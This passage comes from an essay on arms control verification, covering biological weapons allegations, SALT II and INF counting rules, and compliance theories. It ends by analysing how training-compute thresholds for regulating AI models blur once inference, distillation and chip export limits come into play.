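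Fidel Castro replied that the doors of Cuba's institutions were open. Leitenberg thought that the UN or another international body should have sent experts within a day. Instead, former president Jimmy Carter visited one institute, apparently without technical staff, and an American research group later toured nine facilities. The group saw only five of the 11 relevant institutes that Cuba had reported under the convention, and it had said beforehand that its visits would not be thorough inspections. In 2004 Bolton conceded that some sources on Cuba were of questionable reliability but still called the country a biological weapons threat. Although Cuba had offered access, no body had the authority to inspect its laboratories and clear it.

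### Russia's charges about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia had complained for years about American support for laboratories in neighbouring countries. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it claimed that the United States and Ukraine were carrying out military biological work there. Russia raised the charge repeatedly in the Security Council that spring, as Lentzos describes in *Biological weapon allegations*. NATO and the G7 countries warned that Russia might be preparing a pretext for using chemical or biological weapons itself.

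On June 29 Russia requested a formal meeting under Article V, only the second in the convention's history. Cuba called the first in 1997, when it accused the United States of releasing insects to damage Cuban crops, and that meeting ended inconclusively.

Representatives of 89 member states and Syria, which had signed but not ratified the convention, attended the meeting in Geneva that September. As evidence, Russia cited an American patent that it said could be useful in biological warfare, and a Turkish drone that could carry spraying equipment. It also pointed to money from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had supported Ukrainian laboratories under a 2005 agreement with Ukraine's health ministry, and argued that the laboratories kept microbes that had little to do with the main diseases in Ukraine.

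Russia's argument about microbes was the most relevant to Article I. In *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that judging the laboratories' purpose required knowing the country's actual health problems. That is sensible under a purpose test, but a public health laboratory may keep samples of rare diseases so that it can recognise them when they appear, so a mismatch between its samples and the most common illnesses proves little. The other evidence was even weaker. A patent doesn't show that anyone has built the invention, and a drone that can spray liquids is not necessarily designed to spray germs. The Pentagon money came from a programme for reducing biological threats, which the United States and Ukraine openly defended together with eight other countries. Russia relied on these points in combination, as Reagan had in his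 argument about Soviet missile defences.

The United States and Ukraine answered the charges at the meeting. Lentzos counted 42 states that rejected the allegations and 12 that took no side but supported the convention and its procedures. Another 25 did not state a position publicly. Eight, including China and Iran, thought that Russia had raised questions that deserved answers, but none of them joined it in alleging a violation. The meeting was private and produced no record of the discussion, although states published more than 70 papers. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) says in one sentence that the participants reached no consensus on the outcome. Consensus was hardly possible because Russia, the United States and Ukraine would all have had to agree.

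In October Russia made the first complaint under Article VI. It gave the Security Council a 310-page dossier with the same information it had presented in Geneva, and proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States. The commission would have had four weeks to report, and the proposal did not explain how it would gather or test evidence. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no such weapons work in Ukraine, but had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

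On November 2, 2022, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022). The proposal needed nine votes, and any of its three opponents could have vetoed it even if it had received them. Some members that abstained still doubted the charge. Ireland and Albania said that Russia had produced no credible evidence. Norway called it "deeply problematic" for a state to draft the resolution on its own complaint, and Ghana had wanted competent institutions to assess the laboratories before anyone reached a conclusion.

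The process ended without a finding because no body had the power to make one over the objections of the governments involved. The public evidence does not support Russia's charge, but Ukraine and the United States received no formal ruling in their favour, and Russia could go on saying that nobody had answered its questions. Mahley had warned in 2001 that inspections would encourage unfounded allegations. In 2022 his government faced allegations that it considered unfounded and had no report from international inspectors to cite in reply. Brazil and India used the Council debate to call again for a binding verification agreement. Russia and China had also asked for one in a joint statement three weeks before the invasion.

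### The convention in 2025 and 2026

The charge came back in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released documents that her office said showed long-standing American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. A Russian general, Alexei Rtishchev, called the documents further proof that Ukraine had violated the convention and said Russia would take the matter to international forums, the state news outlet Vesti.ru (2026) reported. An Irish fact-check by Raymond (2026), *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, treated the release as misinformation. Russia needed to show that the laboratories were doing forbidden work, which evidence of American funding cannot establish.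 The funding itself was never the main point in dispute, since Russia had cited the 2005 agreement four years earlier and the United States had publicly defended the programme.

The United States makes its own accusations in its April 2025 compliance report, whose biological section covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (US State Department, 2025). Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's firm assessment that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. On China, the report described continuing military research on microbes and toxins with potential military uses, some of it involving AI, and repeated a complaint that Beijing had not disclosed enough, according to The Washington Times (2025). Research with potential military uses would be expected in either a defensive or an offensive programme.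 Without access to the laboratories or the underlying intelligence, outsiders can't tell how much the American conclusion depends on what the Chinese scientists are doing and how much on distrust of their government.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might help analysts search scientific papers, purchasing records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. But governments might refuse to share the data it needed, and better pattern-matching alone would not show why a laboratory was keeping a particular microbe.

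At the end of 2026, the convention had no verification system, and member states were still discussing how to strengthen it. Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures should cover threats to farming and equipment as well as risks from AI. The convention's working group met in Geneva on December 7. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to tighten controls and warned that AI could greatly increase the danger from biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

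## What negotiators and scholars learned from these disputes, 1972 to 2023

The Biological Weapons Convention makes legality depend on purpose but assigns no one to judge it. American and Soviet nuclear negotiators faced the same difficulty in the 1970s. They increasingly wrote rules based on what satellites could observe, regardless of purpose.

### Counting weapons by type

The 1972 talks produced the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The next treaty, SALT II, set a separate, lower limit on launchers for missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at its own target. But a satellite photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are inside.

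The negotiators solved this by counting whole types. Under SALT II, the US-Soviet *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), a single test of a launcher with a multiple-warhead missile put every launcher of that type under the lower limit. A missile type that had flown with two or more separately aimed warheads counted as a multiple-warhead type, even if it had also flown with one. Near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, silos for single-warhead missiles stood among very similar silos for multiple-warhead missiles, and SALT II counted them all under the lower limit.

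A rule like this over-counts by design. A state that keeps single-warhead missiles in silos that count as multiple-warhead uses up part of its allowance, but the other side no longer has to prove what is inside. The rule also gives the state a reason to make the two kinds of silo look different, which SALT II required for launchers that either side built or converted later.

Aircraft needed an exception because some planes of a bomber type did other work. SALT II counted every plane of the B-52, B-1, Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences". These were features, visible to the other side's satellites, that showed the plane could not do a heavy bomber's job. The absence of a bomb bay would qualify, but a different coat of paint would not, because the plane could still drop bombs. The Soviet Union promised to give its 31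 Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

Two Soviet aircraft show the limits of the method. The Tupolev-142, which hunted submarines, closely resembled the Tupolev-95 bomber, so the negotiators declared it a different type and exempted it from the rule on observable differences. The Backfire, a newer bomber, might have been able to reach the United States under some conditions, but SALT II did not list it as a heavy bomber. Although the counting rules were meant to avoid relying on promises about intent, the Soviet Union gave a separate assurance, reprinted in Croker (2012), that it did not intend to give the Backfire intercontinental range.

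Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, though both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The six-month deadline for the tankers therefore never began.

### Banning a whole class

The INF Treaty went further by eliminating ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges, whether nuclear or conventional. Once the two countries had destroyed their stocks, even one such missile was a violation, so inspectors no longer had to count missiles or determine what they were for.

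The ban also made it possible to end inspections. Vaynman and Volpe report in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that American and Soviet officials feared inspectors would use their visits to observe other weapons and factories. The treaty therefore limited intrusive inspections to a fixed period, after which each side would rely on its own intelligence.

This worked well for missiles that both sides agreed were in the class, but the later disputes concerned missiles near its range limits. By then inspections had ended, and Russia could argue that the RS-26 was intercontinental and that the 9M729 had a range of less than 500 kilometres.

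### Private talks in the Standing Consultative Commission

Neither kind of rule could cover every case, so the two governments also needed a place to discuss the cases left out. The Standing Consultative Commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner and a deputy from each side. Under its regulations, it could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed.

Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner, defended this privacy before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in 1979. He said it let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that a violation had occurred and that the agreements were failing. He also thought governments should raise questions as soon as they had established the facts, because delay created suspicion and might tempt the Soviet Union to test American resolve.

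One of the commission's early cases concerned silos of an unfamiliar design that the United States found the Soviet Union building in 1973. The Interim Agreement banned new launchers for intercontinental missiles, but Soviet officials said the silos were underground posts for controlling launches. American analysts came to believe this but still worried that the silos could be converted into launchers. A Pentagon paper attached to Connor's White House memorandum *SALT Compliance* (1976) estimated that the pattern of construction could eventually produce about 150 potential launchers. The analysts had found no feature that ruled out conversion, and the Soviet side would not agree to add one. The United States closed the matter in early 1977 after deciding that the silos were in use as control posts, but it kept watching them.

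The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction work. In 1973 the crews began using shelters of about 2,700 square feet, roughly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. The United States said the shelters kept off the weather, but they also blocked the view of Soviet satellites. The United States cut their size by almost half in 1977, but the Soviet Union was still dissatisfied, and in 1979 the United States stopped using them. SALT II then banned any silo shelter that impeded verification, so the two governments never had to agree on why the crews had used them.

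Some violations were clear and fairly minor. The Soviet Union was supposed to have dismantled 51 old launchers by early 1976 to make room for new ones on submarines, but it had not finished 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans could raise it. They promised to finish by June 1 and to start no more sea trials of the replacement submarines until the work was done, and they kept both promises.

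The commission was much less successful with the SS-19 missile. In 1972 the United States had wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but could not get it to agree on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation issued its own definition, and the Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. By early 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-19, which had about 50% more volume than the light missile before it. This broke no agreed rule, so the commission had nothing to enforce. It deferred the question to the SALT II negotiators, who defined a heavy missile by its weight and the weight it could carry.

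Graybeal told the senators that clear, shared definitions were essential, and cited the SS-19 as a warning against relying on one side's interpretation. But he also thought a treaty could be too specific. If the ABM Treaty had set numerical limits on testing "in an ABM mode", he said, the other side could have designed its tests around them. The history of that phrase supports him on both points, since the agreed definition of 1978 was easier to apply but covered less than the American statement of 1972.

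The commission also depended on both governments wanting it to work. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that its role shrank greatly during Reagan's first term, and that public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion even harder. The Krasnoyarsk dispute began in those years, and the commission did not resolve it.

### Management or enforcement

Scholars have disagreed over what this record means. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, start from the view that governments usually intend to keep their treaties. A government helps write the treaty, so it is unlikely to sign one that badly harms its interests, and following a settled rule takes less effort than reopening the question every time. They think most non-compliance comes from vague language, a state's limited capacity to do what it promised, or the time that social and economic changes take, and that punishment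 does little about any of these. They recommend that the parties instead exchange information, clarify the rules and help states that have fallen behind. They also think a treaty can succeed without perfect compliance, provided the overall level is acceptable for the treaty's purpose.

The shelters and the late dismantling fit this account well, but the SS-19 is harder to reconcile with it. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that Soviet negotiators deliberately left terms in the 1972 agreements undefined where they had weapons under development. The paper is a hostile account of Soviet conduct, but the timing of the SS-19 is consistent with this claim. If a state keeps a rule vague so it can use the gap later, vagueness doesn't really explain its conduct, and offering to clarify the rule won't help until the state wants it clarified.

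Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make a different objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accept that states mostly comply and that enforcement has played little part. But they attribute much of this compliance to the kind of treaties states choose to sign, which often require little more than the states would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties without enforcement is therefore weak evidence about treaties that require more. They call an agreement deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would otherwise do. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating while the others comply, and the stronger the punishment needed to deter it.

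The logic can be put as a simple condition. A state that thinks only of costs and benefits will comply if:

gain from cheating < probability that others establish the violation × cost of their response

Suppose a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 40 from the response if others established a violation. It will comply if it thinks the chance of that is more than one in four. Dual-use ambiguity lowers that chance. If it falls to one in ten, the loss would have to exceed 100 to deter cheating. On this view, ambiguity matters most in deep agreements, and better monitoring and harsher penalties can partly substitute for each other.

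The weakness of the enforcement account, at least for arms control between great powers, is that the main available punishment is to leave the treaty, which also frees the violator from its limits. Iraq gave up its missiles quickly in 2003 while facing the threat of invasion, but nobody could threaten to invade Russia over the 9M729.

### How much doubt governments will accept

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher puts more weight on politics. In her account, no technical standard determines how much verification is enough. People who expect a treaty to make them safer will accept some doubt about the other side's compliance, while people who distrust the treaty or the other government will find the same doubt intolerable. Both groups may ask for "adequate" verification but mean different things by it.

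Graybeal told the senators much the same thing, drawing on his experience. He said intelligence agencies do the monitoring, but whether it is adequate is a political judgment. Someone who thinks a small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack may not worry much about detecting every violation, he said, while someone who fears for the survival of American forces will want to monitor the details.

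The Krasnoyarsk radar divided American officials even though they were looking at the same photographs. The Heritage Foundation later complained in a paper that the State Department treated the radar as a mere technical violation and wanted only to keep persuading Moscow to comply. Other agencies wanted Reagan to declare a material breach.

This explanation is hard to test, since anyone can say afterwards that a government tolerated whatever it wanted to. It is more useful as a warning that better evidence may not settle a dispute if the parties disagree about how much evidence they need.

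### Why inspection can expose too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side must reveal enough for the other to detect cheating, but the same information can help an enemy attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds only the permitted number of missiles also learns where the missiles are and how the base protects them. A state that is complying fully may therefore still have good reason to refuse inspection.

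Acceptable inspection can be pictured as a range between the minimum access one state needs for reassurance and the maximum the inspected state can safely allow. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no inspection arrangement will satisfy both states, even if both want an agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe expect almost no arms control agreements on a technology whose military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and which is highly integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. They call this combination a "dead zone".

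They tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Some changed enough over time for the authors to code them more than once, which gave 29 episodes:

| Type of technology | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970; early satellites |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | 16 | Aircraft, warships, cruise missiles |
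| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology after 1953 |

The authors judge that 23 of the episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. In three of the 16 successes in the second row, the victors in a war imposed the agreement on a defeated state. The authors count these three as neutral.

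Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile programme. The United States therefore asked for extensive inspections when it proposed a missile freeze in 1964, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides reached agreements. Satellite cameras also improved in these years, but the authors found that the intelligence reports attributed the change to differences in the rockets.

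In space, military and civilian technology became harder to tell apart. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite systems, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

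Nuclear technology helps explain why arms control can work even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspecting it reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets. They did not raise wider military risks, and they saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no bomb.

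There is reason to be careful with the coding. Chemical technology and biotechnology after 1953 receive the same scores. Both have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and both are little integrated into the armed forces and highly integrated into the economy. Yet the study puts chemical technology among the narrow uses and biotechnology among the wide ones. This grouping fits the outcomes, since only the chemical treaty has inspectors, but the scores alone do not justify it. Putting both in the same group would make the pattern less clear.

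The other problem is that the theory measures how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, and a treaty may depend on a different distinction. Under the theory, cruise missiles count as easy to distinguish because nobody confuses one with a civilian product. The dispute over the 9M729 was about whether a military missile was for ships or land, and how far it could fly. The theory may be right that states can reach agreements on cruise missiles and still be of little use in predicting whether they will later quarrel over them.

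Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, where technologies are hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Their appendix also lists semiconductors and high-performance computers as having both traits. They exclude these two from their test because they are not weapons, and because states were so uninterested in limiting them that a lack of agreements would prove little.

### The cases side by side

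The disputes in the table differ in what would have counted as proof, and in whether both sides could obtain it.

| Case | What looked alike | What decided it | How long it took | What happened to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-5 radar | Recording missile tests and upgrading an air-defence system | Nothing, but the activity stopped | About two months after the American complaint in 1975 | The ABM Treaty continued |
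| Krasnoyarsk radar | Space tracking and early warning | Location and direction, then a Soviet admission | Six years | The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002 |
| Soviet test yields | Tests at the 150-kiloton limit and above it | Known yields and joint measurement | About five years from Reagan's charge | The test treaty took effect in 1990 |
| Alleged Chinese test of 2020 | A small nuclear explosion, a mining blast and an earthquake | Nothing yet | Unsettled in late 2026 | The test ban was already not in force |
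| Al Samoud 2 | A light test missile and a longer-range weapon | Iraq's own data, assessed by a UN panel | Three months after inspectors returned | Iraq was destroying the missiles when war began |
| 9M729 | Tests of a naval missile and of a ground missile | No evidence that both sides accepted | Unsettled after six years | The INF Treaty ended in 2019 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Defensive research and weapons work | Defectors' accounts | More than a decade | The convention continues without inspectors |
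| American biodefence projects | Studying a threat and building a weapon | Nobody ruled on them | Unsettled since 2001 | The convention continues |
| Laboratories in Ukraine | Public health work and weapons work | Nobody had the power to rule | Unsettled since 2022 | The convention continues |

Ambiguity caused some of these disputes. American estimates of Soviet test yields were too high because of the geology, and the quarrel eased once both sides had better measurements. Opponents of a test ban had made use of real uncertainty. The American biodefence projects also raised a real question about what Article I permits. The evidence never showed whether the SA-5 radar dispute was more than a misunderstanding.

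In other disputes, the ambiguity served as cover. The Soviet government classified the Krasnoyarsk radar as a space-tracking station to get around the ABM Treaty, and hid a huge biological weapons programme behind the permission for defensive research. If the American account of the 9M729 is correct, Russia used the INF Treaty's exemption for naval missiles in the same way, although Washington may also have wanted to leave that treaty because of China. Iraq made a similar argument about the payload of the Al Samoud 2, but it failed because the UN's rule applied regardless of payload.

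Russia's charge about Ukrainian laboratories looks most like a pretext. Russia had weak evidence, made the charge after invading, and kept repeating it after the Security Council declined to investigate. But its private motives remain unknown, and a government can believe a poorly supported charge. China also says the American accusation over its alleged 2020 test is a pretext. The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes that accusation.

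None of the four explanations fits every case. The managerial explanation works best for disputes in which both sides wanted to keep the treaty and could measure something together. It works poorly for the Soviet biological programme, which clarification would not have stopped. The enforcement explanation accounts for Iraq's quick compliance and perhaps for Russia's refusal to comply. The technological explanation works best for whether states can agree to inspections at all. Politics seems to matter most for what happens to a treaty after one party accuses another of a violation, since the length and seriousness of a dispute do not reliably predict whether the treaty survives. The United States left the INF Treaty after six years of argument over the 9M729 missile, but it kept the ABM Treaty through six years of argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar and for 13 years after the Soviet Union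 conceded.

### Why the ABM Treaty ended

The United States did not accuse Russia of cheating when it left the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on December 13, 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. He said the treaty hindered the development of defences the country needed against missiles from terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea.

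The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles but not against short-range ones, and the same interceptor might work against both. In September 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed that a state could deploy slower interceptors if it had not tested them against targets faster than five kilometres a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Like the SALT II negotiators, they replaced an argument about capability with a rule about tests, but the agreement never took effect.

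Clearer definitions could not have resolved President George W. Bush's conflict with the ABM Treaty. He wanted to defend the whole country against long-range missiles, which Article I plainly prohibited, and he did not need a disputed radar to justify leaving. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

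## AI limits based on training compute, and why the line blurred, 2023 to 2026

Most rules and proposals for limiting advanced AI use a numerical threshold, as the 1974 test treaty did. The threshold applies to the number of operations used to train a model. A purpose test would have been hard to write, because developers train general-purpose models and learn the full range of what they can do only afterwards.

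### Why regulators chose training compute

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the European Union had put a similar threshold into law.

Training compute had practical advantages over other measures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Outsiders can check the figure from hardware use without seeing the developer's code. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies.

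Compute was also a fair guide to ability at the time. Developers build a language model in two main stages: pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, and post-training, which makes the model more useful, for example through reinforcement learning. Larger models pre-trained on more text were reliably more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its law, so a regulator who counted only pre-training would have missed little of the total.

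Engineers can estimate pre-training compute from the model itself:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to predict the token and four to calculate how to adjust the weight. By this estimate, training Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can compare this figure with an estimate based on the number of chips and how long they ran. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models.

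### The thresholds and what they trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for advanced models at 10^26 FLOP. The strictest thresholds are in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of AI far more capable than people, published it in November 2025.

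| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10^23 | A model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer must document it |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents. In California the heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
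| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | The developer may train only with declaration and oversight |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 in total, or 10^23 in post-training | The treaty prohibits the training |

In the EU, a miscount means that a company files unnecessary reports or fails to file required ones, and the Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Under the draft treaty, a miscount could mean that a state violates the treaty or is falsely accused of doing so. The margin for error would also be small, because the 5,000-chip cluster described earlier, which performs 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, would reach the treaty's ceiling in under six days.

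### How inference became part of training

In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts (the model's attempts at a task) can take most of the compute. Generating one token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a developer discards most attempts and so generates six tokens for every one it trains on. Generation then takes about 12 operations per weight for every six used for training, so two-thirds of the training job's compute is inference.

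The proportion can be much higher. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing one practice move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so the program used more than 500 times as much compute on playing as on adjusting its weights.

This was a minor complication for language models while developers did little reinforcement learning. That changed with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for which post-training took about 20% of the compute. Epoch AI found that compute for training models to reason had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

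Developers also use models to write training data for other models. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4, some of which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Generating such text is the same kind of computation as answering customers. A company could even save its answers to customers and train on them a year later, which would make the original computation both a service and a step in training.

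In a related technique called distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with only 3% of the training compute. A rule that counted only the small model's own training would miss almost all of the compute behind it.

Models can also become more capable without any change to their weights if users let them reason for longer. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. o1 scored 77% on hard science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on difficult mathematics problems, up from 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for pre-training. Some of the gain came from o1 reasoning for longer when answering questions, which a limit on training compute would not cover.

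Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and ability. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, then after three years 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. Governments that wanted to keep the same cap on ability would have to keep lowering the compute limit and agree on each reduction.

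### What counts under a cap of 10^24 FLOP

Under a hypothetical cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could legally pre-train a model with 20 billion weights on 6.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer then used 3 × 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which breaks the cap.

The developer might object that two-thirds of the compute for reinforcement learning went to inference. If only the operations that adjust weights count, that stage took 1 × 10^23 operations and the total is 9 × 10^23, which is within the limit. The parties would also have to decide whether to count the 2 × 10^23 operations the developer used beforehand to generate training data.

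| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and weight adjustments | 9 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Pre-training and all reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training, weight adjustments and data generation | 1.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Everything | 1.3 × 10^24 | No |

The MIRI draft's separate limit on post-training removes some of this difficulty, because 3 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would exceed that limit regardless of the total training compute. But if the parties did not count the compute used for rollouts, the developer would be exactly at the limit.

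The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts compute broadly, including any used before a model's release for activities "intended to enhance" its capabilities, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines follow the same approach, so the developer in the example would have used 1.3 × 10^24. However, the word "intended" means that whether a model crosses the numerical threshold can depend on the developer's purpose. A developer could say that it had generated synthetic data to test a product and only later decided to train on it.

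Erben and colleagues suggest a test that depends less on intent. They would count a computation if it directly adjusts the final model's weights, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Rollouts would therefore count, but a dataset that other developers could reuse would not, even if a model wrote it. Under this test, the 2 × 10^23 in the example would probably be exempt if a different model had generated the data for general use. The study is by outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position, so the law already has two plausible readings on synthetic data.

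Even this test leaves hard cases, and the study examines one in Tülu, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers collected answers from Tülu and other models, had GPT-4o grade them, and trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues treat all the answers as reusable data and do not count the compute that produced them, although some came from Tülu itself. They do count the compute that produced AlphaGo Zero's practice moves, which also came from the model in training, because those moves would be much less useful to another model. An output's usefulness to another model is a matter of degree, and a government in a dispute could argue it either way.

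They would also excuse developers from tracking in detail any activities that together take less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. Data generation in the example is about 15% of the total, so it could go unreported. This exemption is reasonable for their purpose of picking out the 10 or 20 most advanced models for closer attention, but it could hide a violation of a treaty cap.

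The Commission also had to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Other proposals would limit a company's total compute for improving AI instead of the compute for each model. They avoid the question of when a model counts as new, but they require a definition of which work improves AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to provide one in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*

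### Chips built to fit export limits

American export rules show how a company may behave near a computing threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The department calculated the score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it worked on.

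Nvidia's A100 chip scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of its next chip and called that version the H800.

The limit on data exchange targeted large clusters, in which thousands of chips must constantly share results during training, but it did not prevent large training runs. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula above its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the draft treaty's ceiling.

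In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange limit and set new limits based on processing score and on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, below one of the new limits of 2,400. The H20 was far slower than Nvidia's best chips at the calculations that dominate training, but it moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which is useful for inference. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, and three months later it said it would grant them.

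Nvidia complied with the export rules as written. Like Russia with the RS-26 missile, it met a definition by a narrow margin, and its critics argued about the definition's purpose. But the United States could change its export rules alone. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would control the new chip the next day. Parties to a treaty would need each other's consent to change a definition, and the state that gained from the old one would have a reason to refuse.

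### Errors in outside estimates

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as prices, speed and known chip purchases. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these models set performance records. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic later clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning.

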